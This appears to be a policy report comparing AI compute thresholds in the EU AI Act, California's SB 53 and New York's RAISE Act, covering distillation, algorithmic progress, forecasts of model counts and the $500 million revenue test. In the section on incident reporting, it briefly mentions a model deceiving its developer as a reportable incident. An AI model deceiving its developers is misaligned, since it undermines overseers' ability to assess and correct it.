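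None of the three laws makes the adjustment that Pistillo and Villalobos recommended, and the EU expressly leaves out the parent's training compute.

### New York's abandoned distillation clause

New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost above $5 million. In the text published by the New York State Senate, this clause applied only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the frontier model. A developer could have argued that its smaller model was not covered because it had kept only part of the frontier model's ability.

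The clause also had a narrower effect than the definition suggests. The act's duties applied only to "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for training such models. A start-up that distilled another company's best model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act. The clause would mainly have affected the smaller models of companies that the act already covered. Before releasing one, such a company would have had to write a safety protocol and set up safeguards against "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. It could not have released the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

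*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026) confirms that the March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause. Governor Hochul had given only a general reason for changing the act. In a memorandum quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That does not explain why lawmakers removed the clause instead of making it more precise.

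The change matters most for a large company that distils its best model into a small one using, say, 5 × 10^24 operations. That compute would cost about $7 million at the chip rental price assumed earlier. Under the original act, the company would have needed a safety protocol for the small model. Under the amended act, it probably does not even have to publish a transparency report, although the state could argue that the small model is a "substantially modified version" of the large one.

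### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress means improvements in a model's design or training method that let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Estimates of its speed differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, draws on three earlier works. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares the compute that models of similar ability needed at different times, but calls its method "quite unreliable" because it had so little data. The table also includes the 7.5-fold progress that Mertens and colleagues found across all developers over about 19 months.

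| Estimate | Factor by which the compute needed falls each year | Time for 10^26 operations to fall to 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| *The Closing Window* | 3 to 60 | 7 months to 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2 to 400, median about 10 | 5 months to 3.3 years, median 1 year |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 | 1.9 years |

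The times in the last column assume that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is often untrue. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. They then trained small models with and without some of the innovations from that period. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten, and they estimated from other research that the remaining ones added less than another factor of ten. This implies a total gain of under 100-fold for small models.

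Much of the missing progress appeared only as the researchers increased the compute. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gave a factor of 77. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. But their largest model had only about 29 million parameters, so their results for modern models depend on a very long extrapolation.

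If Gundlach and colleagues are right, this progress mainly benefited developers with large amounts of compute, whom the thresholds already tend to cover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large training runs. It also models an extreme case in which a developer's compute limits how much ability it can gain from better algorithms, so a small developer could not use them to match a large one.

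The fiftyfold saving that Mertens and colleagues found shows that small models have also improved considerably. This is compatible with the finding of Gundlach and colleagues, who mainly tested changes in model design, because the fiftyfold figure also reflects better data, fine-tuning and help from larger models. A small developer may therefore gain more from these than from a new design.

Neither the EU nor the American states adjust the count for efficiency. California considered doing so in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos note that an early draft also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That test would have accounted for better algorithms, but it required developers to predict performance before training, and lawmakers removed it before passing the bill.

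The simpler remedy is to lower the threshold. *The Closing Window* argues that governments must do so if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. Lowering the threshold would eventually stop working if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a threshold. Regulators might learn that the models just above it are harmless, or cheaper chips might bring in many small developers who would struggle to comply.

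### More computation for each answer

A trained model's answers can improve considerably without further training if it reasons at length before answering, or attempts a problem many times and keeps the best result.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated in 2025 that a developer can usually manage with about 100 times less training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than is most efficient. For mathematics and coding, they estimated that training compute could be 1,000 to 10,000 times lower if compute per answer were 100,000 to a million times higher. They recommended that lawmakers take compute per answer into account.

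In a similar example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that would take 10^26 training operations may take only 10^24 if the model computes for longer. Ansari relies on Pistillo and Villalobos for this and did not measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that such methods improve finished models but does not estimate how much training they replace.

Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten such models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although it remained the largest factor. It is therefore well established that compute used while answering adds ability, but not how much training it can replace.

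The extra compute per answer also adds up quickly for a popular product. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses 10^14 per answer and needs 1,000 times more to match a model trained with 10^26. Each answer then takes 10^17 operations, and after about a billion answers the developer has used as much extra compute as it saved in training. Using more compute per answer instead of more training makes more sense for a few valuable tasks, such as a difficult research problem, than for a chatbot with millions of users.

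The laws count the compute used for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but none counts the compute the model then uses to answer its users. That compute would be difficult to count because the amount varies with each question and a developer cannot know the total before release.

### Whether a first filter is enough

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued early against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Besides longer computation, Ansari points to software that gives models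 tools and memory, and to compression, which lets capable models run on consumer hardware.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of a threshold. They see it as an initial filter that identifies models worth examining, and they think evaluations of those models should then determine which precautions are necessary.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested and which preceded SB 53, advised against relying on training compute alone. It concluded that, if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as a first filter. Its objections included better algorithms, the shift towards using more compute when a model answers, the difficulty of accounting for distillation, and the fact that compute does not measure how many people use a model. Public comments on the draft disagreed about whether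 compute thresholds are useful, but all those that addressed the question acknowledged significant flaws.

The two sides are closer than Hooker's language suggests, since Ansari would also keep thresholds as a first screen. They differ more over what to do about models below the threshold. If a model above the threshold is harmless, an evaluation can show this and the regulator can relax the rules, but the law does not require anyone to evaluate a dangerous model below it. Using the threshold as a first filter therefore works only if it is low enough or the regulator has another way to bring such models under the rules. In the EU, the Commission can do this by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP.

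California has no such power. In the findings of SB 53, its legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the findings.

The evidence supports Hooker's objection to thresholds that never change. In every estimate in the table above, the compute needed for a given ability falls by at least half each year. Ansari is right that compute alone does not determine ability, but it still has a large influence on which models lead. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for a growing share of the best models' performance, at least until March 2025 and for models that do not reason at length. Leading developers also keep spending more on compute,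 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

A compute threshold is better at identifying today's leading models than every model with a particular dangerous ability. The compute needed to train a model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon falls as methods improve, but SB 53's threshold stays fixed at 10^26 operations. The law uses that threshold to identify leading models, yet its definition of catastrophic risk covers specific dangers that a model behind the frontier could also come to pose.

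The case for using compute as a first filter is weakest when developers try to avoid the threshold. Heim and Koessler argued that cutting compute also cuts a model's ability, but this holds only if the developer keeps its methods fixed. A company with a large model can distil a smaller one that stays below the threshold and retains much of the larger model's ability.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must aim for tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute does better on the first two than evaluations, which are complex and require a finished model. On verification, Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to repeat an evaluation, whereas checking compute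 may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. These criteria make the department more likely to recommend a new compute threshold than a different measure. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can recommend changes to the law in its annual reports, starting in 2028.

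## The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds

A company whose largest model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train can be subject to the EU's stricter duties but to no frontier duties in California or New York. In mid-2025, most of the largest known models were between the two thresholds. The leading developers have very probably passed the higher threshold since then, so the gap now matters mainly to companies some way behind them.

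### Known models between the thresholds

The most detailed public list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used to train AI models. It runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. Its researchers looked for them among recent releases by companies with enough chips, the top models in benchmark rankings (including Chinese rankings) and the most downloaded large models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

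Of the 33 models, 23 have estimates between 10^25 and 10^26, counting two almost exactly at the lower threshold. Only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI gave no figure for the other eight, which include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but thought they probably exceeded 10^25.

| Model between the thresholds | Developer | Estimated operations | Basis of the estimate |
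| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and training tokens |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, United States | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, United States | 3.4 × 10^25 | Company's remarks on cost |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance, China | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and training tokens |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, China | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and training tokens |
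| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral, France | 2.1 × 10^25 | Its predecessor, its chips and benchmark scores |
| Mistral Large | Mistral, France | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and cloud prices |

The 33 models come from twelve developers, of which only Mistral is European. A single frontier model is enough to bring a company under the American laws, so the gap matters most to companies whose largest model falls within it. In mid-2025, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei appeared to be in that position.

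The EU does not necessarily regulate every model on the list. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training, and some of the Chinese models may never have reached the EU market. The list also predates the leading models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### Companies that publish nothing

Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. Inflection AI published the total training compute for one of these, Inflection-2. For most of the others, the developer disclosed the number of parameters and training tokens. The two Grok models qualify because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, talked publicly about the chips and time used to train them.

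When a developer discloses none of this, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the model's compute and takes the median of those estimates. To allow for better algorithms, it fits the curves only to relatively efficient models.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose true compute it knew, leaving each one out of the data in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. The estimate for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10^25, so an error of up to the average size would put the true figure between 7 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^25.

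Remarks about cost can be even less informative. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, a range that covers almost the entire gap between the thresholds. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the American threshold after all. Grok-3 is therefore the only model on the list with a well-supported estimate above 10^26. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it.

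Test scores are becoming less useful for estimating training compute. Epoch AI did not use them for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on the compute they use while answering. Nor did it use them for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithms had improved by the time of its release and the estimate would have been too high. Both problems are greater for newer models, so outsiders may know less about the training compute of today's leading models than they did about that of the leading models of 2024.

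The European Commission can ask providers for their records, but it still depends heavily on what they report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November 2026 open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including claims about compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, and that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Distillation could also explain such performance, so it would not prove that the report was false.

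### The forecasts of 2025

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many models would pass each threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided the training compute among large and small runs in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

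Their median forecasts appear below, with 90% ranges in brackets. The last two columns are simple calculations from the medians, so they are only a rough guide.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Models between the thresholds | Share of models above 10^25 that also exceed 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 23 | 0% |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 38 | 16% |
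| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 53 | 31% |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 70 | 40% |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 84 | 49% |

In this forecast, the number of models between the thresholds keeps growing, but they make up a shrinking share of all models above the EU threshold of 10^25. By the end of 2028, about half of the models above the EU threshold would also be above the American one.

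Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead extrapolated the size of the largest training run and the number of models released each year. Its main forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. The forecast fell to about 10 if investment levelled off, and rose to about 80 if AI development became very profitable and spread to many companies. Both papers rely on the same Epoch AI database, so the agreement between their forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. The database also leaves out models that are not notable enough, so both forecasts may be too low.

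Nobody can score these forecasts properly yet, because Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 stops in mid-2025. Kumar and Manning were on course up to that point. The midpoint between their figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models above 10^25, and the list has 33. For 10^26, the midpoint is between three and four models, and the list has two, one of them doubtful.

The evidence since then is indirect. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. This is consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast, which implies 32 more during 2026, but "tens" is too vague to confirm that number.

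Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That would pay for about 140 training runs at the American threshold, at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations. Much of the money goes on answering users' questions and on experiments, so the total cannot be converted into a number of models. Still, it shows that cost no longer keeps a leading developer below 10^26, and that investment has not levelled off as it does in Epoch AI's lowest forecast.

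### How long a developer spends in the gap

A fixed threshold falls further behind the largest models each year. Erben and colleagues put the growth in training compute for notable models at four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and Epoch AI's forecast uses 4.6. If a developer's compute grows g-fold a year, it is g^t times as large after t years. The developer has crossed from 10^25 to 10^26 when g^t equals 10, so the crossing takes

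t = ln 10 / ln g

years. This comes to 1.7 years for fourfold growth, 1.4 years for fivefold growth and 1.5 years at Epoch AI's rate.

The actual record is close to this. OpenAI released GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, in March 2023. Grok-3, the first known model above 10^26, came out 23 months later and used 22 times as many, which is almost exactly fivefold growth a year.

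The largest known model of 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, or five times the EU threshold. Three more years of growth at 4.6-fold a year would multiply that by 97, so the largest training run at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, roughly 500 times the EU threshold and 50 times the American one. The companies have not published figures that would confirm this extrapolation, but it is compatible with Kumar and Manning's forecast of two models above 10^27 operations by then.

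For a developer that keeps pace with the leaders, the EU's stricter duties begin to apply to its models about a year and a half before the American ones apply to the company, and after that it has both. A developer whose compute only doubles each year takes 3.3 years to get from the European threshold to the American one. A company whose customers are satisfied with a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might never reach the American threshold, especially if better algorithms let it improve that model's successors without using more compute.

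### The debate over raising the EU threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for updating the threshold as technology develops. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new legislative procedure. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the article contains no formula for updating the threshold automatically. The threshold therefore stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

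In 2025, several parties pushed to raise the European threshold, including the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that the threshold "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models". They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore measures other than compute, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

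In mid-2025, the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list would still have fitted the chairs' assumption. But the number of models was growing faster than the number of companies, and each new systemic-risk model needs its own evaluation.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, but to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, supported both a revision and a rebuttal procedure. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 would free both of Mistral's listed models from the presumption.

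In October 2025, Erben and colleagues proposed raising the European threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations, the same as the American one. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would review it twice a year. Each review would consider how many models exceed the threshold, how much recent models have improved and how far better algorithms have reduced the compute needed. Their study is outside advice and does not represent the Commission's position.

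The AI Office's limited staffing is a practical argument for a higher threshold. The chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. The unit had about 40 in September 2026, according to a New York Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If Kumar and Manning's forecast of 77 models is about right, there would be roughly two models for each member of staff, although some of the models are old or not sold in the EU.

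Erben and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead. The Commission should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow if the aim is to give regulators an early look at the newest abilities, but lower it if the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability.

The wording of the Act supports raising the threshold, since Article 51 defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models. The safety argument is weaker, because a model that can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack keeps that ability when a rival releases a larger model. It may become less dangerous if defenders use newer models to find and repair weaknesses, but a compute threshold does not measure whether they have done so.

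A faster rebuttal procedure would solve part of the problem while keeping an advantage of the present threshold. Providers that contest the presumption must still notify the Commission, so it learns about their models and can question the providers before deciding. With a threshold of 10^26, the Commission would not receive these notifications for models between 10^25 and 10^26.

The Commission had not changed the threshold by early December 2026. It planned to brief national governments on an update in September 2025, as Bertuzzi reported at the time. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, citing an internal note. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

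The European Commission's two most recent public summaries do not mention the threshold. *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) covers a meeting with national governments on 18 November, and *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* covers a meeting of independent experts five days later. The AI Board expects to meet next in early March 2027.

### Changing the American threshold

Only California's legislature can change the 10^26 figure, because it is part of the statute. Lawmakers can ignore the Department of Technology's annual recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, they will by then be about five times as large as they are now.

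New York wrote the same number into its own law, so if California changed its number, the two states' thresholds could differ until New York's legislature acted as well.

### What each change would do to the gap

If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, the European and American figures would match. A small difference would remain, because the EU counts compute used to generate private training data and the American states probably do not. On Epoch AI's list, the 23 models between the current thresholds would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, while Grok-3 and probably Claude Opus 4 still would be. The eight models without estimates could fall on either side. Providers of the 23 would still have the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission could still designate a particular model as systemic-risk.

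A single tenfold increase in the threshold would also give the AI Office only about two years before it faced as many models as it does now. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, 81 models exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, slightly more than the 77 that exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026.

California could close the gap by lowering its threshold to 10^25. That would cover many more companies behind the leaders, though those with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties. If California instead raised its threshold to 10^27 and the EU kept its own, the gap would become a hundredfold. A developer whose compute grew 4.6-fold a year would then take three years to go from the EU threshold to California's, and one whose compute doubled each year would take almost seven.

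Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within that range from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay roughly constant. But developers would find it harder to plan, because a rival's training run could change their duties. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies rarely publish.

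If the largest run is now about 5 × 10^27 operations, such a rule would put the EU threshold at 5 × 10^26, five times the American threshold. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would then be a frontier developer in California, but the EU would no longer presume that its model posed systemic risk.

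## The $500 million revenue test in California and New York

In California and New York, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A lab with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue has only the lighter duties, and a bank with $20 billion in revenue and no frontier model has none.

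### What counts toward $500 million

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that brought the test into New York law, counts affiliates' revenue along with the developer's own. Its definitions of an affiliate and of a large frontier developer match California's. Some summaries of New York's law mention only the developer's own revenue.

Neither law defines gross revenue. In ordinary accounting it means income from sales before costs, so a company can lose billions of dollars a year and still meet the revenue test. Money from investors is not revenue. Interest on that money might be, but at 4% a company would need $12.5 billion in the bank to earn $500 million in interest a year.

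Sales through another company are a more practical problem. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a model through a cloud platform, which keeps $150 million. The developer is above the threshold if it records the full price as revenue, but not if it records only its own $450 million. Which figure it records depends on accounting rules written for purposes other than AI safety. New York's Department of Financial Services could settle such questions by regulation, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency has no comparable power.

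The test counts revenue from all of a company's lines of business. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Very few of them would ever train a frontier model, and companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. But a large retailer would be a large frontier developer as soon as it started training a frontier model.

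Only revenue from a completed calendar year counts. Fast-growing AI companies usually advertise a "run rate" instead, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly sales grow by the same percentage each month, from $10 million in January to $100 million in December, its run rate in December is $1.2 billion. But its revenue for the year is only about $486 million, so it stays in the lighter tier throughout the following year.

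### What the higher tier adds

The table lists the duties in each tier. The California entries are based on *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of the bill.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on each new frontier model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
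| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it, review it every year and explain major changes within 30 days |
| Risks from in-house use | No regular report | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | No addition |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about following the framework |
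| Whistleblowers (California only) | No retaliation against protected employees | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Registration (New York only) | No duty | A disclosure statement and a share of the cost of supervision |

Both laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, although *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes this as a duty of large developers.

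The lighter report contains almost nothing about the model's dangers. A small frontier developer must publish which languages its model supports, but it does not have to assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or describe how it protects the model from theft.

This also weakens the duty to report incidents. Most reportable incidents involve death or injury, which a developer would probably hear about. But one kind involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that has never assessed that risk may not recognise such an incident.

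### How the figure reached $500 million

At the start of July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test and applied to any developer above 10^26 operations. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Its July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), traces the figure to Anthropic, which had used it in a proposal for transparency rules a few days before.

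In early September the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, raised the figure to $500 million. The September analysis lists this among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of compulsory audits and a cut in the maximum penalty. It gives no separate reason for choosing $500 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

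The September changes did not simply exempt more companies, because they also created the lower tier.

| Annual revenue of a developer above 10^26 operations | July 2025 amendments | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $100 million | No duties | Lighter duties |
| $100 million to $500 million | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| Above $500 million | Full duties | Full duties, though fewer than in July |

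Only the companies in the middle row gained. The smallest frontier developers ended up with more duties than they would have had under the July amendments.

New York's act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. By the time Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed to replace this threshold with the revenue test, as the National Law Review noted. The amendment aligned the law with California's, as intended, and Hochul had complained in general terms that the bill lacked specificity. Neither point explains why revenue is a better measure than spending.

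Morrison Foerster concludes that the change narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties. It frees a start-up that has spent $400 million on training and earned $50 million in revenue from those duties. But it extends them to some established companies, such as one with $10 billion of revenue that spends $80 million on its only frontier model. That company would have had no duties under the original act but is a large frontier developer under the amended one.

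The two measures also differ in timing, because a developer spends money on compute before its model is finished but usually earns revenue from the model only after release.

### A worked example of the time lag

Suppose a laboratory with no affiliates trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026. It earns $300 million that year and $900 million in 2027.

| Period | Revenue that counts | Status |
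| --- | --- | --- |
| From the start of training in 2026 | 2025 revenue, below $500 million | Frontier developer in California |
| 1 January to 31 December 2027 | $300 million from 2026 | Frontier developer in both states |
| From 1 January 2028 | $900 million from 2027 | Large frontier developer in both states |

If the laboratory's 2027 sales are spread evenly through the year, they pass $500 million in late July, more than five months before the heavier duties begin. It could release a second, much larger model in December 2027 with only the basic report, even though its sales for the year would already exceed $800 million.

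The developer must have a framework on 1 January 2028, because neither law gives a newly large developer extra time to write one. The framework has to cover all its frontier models, including those already released. But the fuller transparency report is due only when a developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one, so there may never be a report for the model from December 2027.

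The lag also applies when revenue falls. A company whose revenue drops from $600 million in 2027 to $400 million in 2028 keeps the heavier duties throughout 2028 and loses them in 2029.

Using the previous year's revenue keeps a developer's status fairly stable during the year and bases it on accounts that an auditor can check. The drawback is a one-year lag, which can cover an entire generation of models because the largest training runs have been growing more than fourfold a year.

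### Affiliates and separate companies

Both laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with its own. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, even indirectly through several companies. Without this rule, a rich company could avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

Elon Musk's xAI, for example, meets the compute test because its Grok-3 model took well over 10^26 operations to train. Its AI business alone might not have met the revenue test at first. Bloomberg reported revenue of about $107 million for the third quarter of 2025, or $428 million a year at that rate. But SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and the many billions of dollars SpaceX earns each year from rockets and satellite internet now count toward the test, although almost none of that revenue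 comes from AI.

Moving Grok into a new company would not avoid the revenue threshold, because SpaceX would control that company too. Selling the AI business to another company that Musk controlled would not avoid it either, because that company and SpaceX would be under common control. SpaceX's revenue may have counted toward xAI's total even before the takeover, if Musk already controlled both companies. xAI had also merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X's advertising revenue was probably enough to put xAI over the threshold without SpaceX's.

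Neither law specifies how soon a takeover can make a small developer a large frontier developer. Both count the revenue that the developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding year, which could mean its present affiliates or those it had that year. Suppose a company with $5 billion of revenue buys a small frontier developer in June. On the first reading, the developer becomes a large frontier developer on the day of the sale; on the second, its status doesn't change until 1 January. The first reading fits the wording slightly better, because the laws describe the affiliates in the present and only the revenue in the past.

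An investor without control is not an affiliate, so a technology company could put $5 billion into a laboratory for a minority stake and its own revenue would not count toward the $500 million. The laws do not define control, so a large stake combined with board seats or a veto over major decisions could lead to a dispute over whether the investor has control. New York requires privately held large frontier developers to name every owner of 5% or more, which would help the state identify affiliates. But only companies that already accept that they are large have to file this information.

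The second limit is that the affiliate rule adds up revenue but not compute. If one subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and its sister company trains it further with 5 × 10^25, each has used less than 10^26. New York's law partly addresses this by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could therefore treat the two subsidiaries as a single developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. California's definitions don't include this phrase, so its Attorney General would have to argue that the two were in effect a single company, or that the first company's training counts toward the second's total.

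*More on SB 53* warns that large buyers may also outsource regulated work to smaller companies that are exempt. The revenue test limits this. If a bank pays an independent laboratory $600 million to train a frontier model, that payment counts as revenue and makes the laboratory a large developer the following year. A $400 million payment would not make it one, and neither would an investment of any size that didn't give the investor control.

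### Which developers are in the lighter tier

The lighter tier covers developers with a lot of compute and little revenue, which could include several American start-ups. Safe Superintelligence had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, that would pay for about 40 training runs at the threshold. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, before it had a product on sale. Neither company had disclosed a model above 10^26 operations by the end of 2025, so outsiders could not tell whether either was a frontier developer.

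Two Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, published their revenue when they prepared to list in Hong Kong. Zhipu earned about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in 2024, and MiniMax earned about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. Both figures are far below $500 million, but the compute test of 10^26 operations already excluded the two companies. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on about 23 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.4 × 10^24 operations. MiniMax's M2 uses 10 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed about 1,700 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, many times more than any developer is known to have used.

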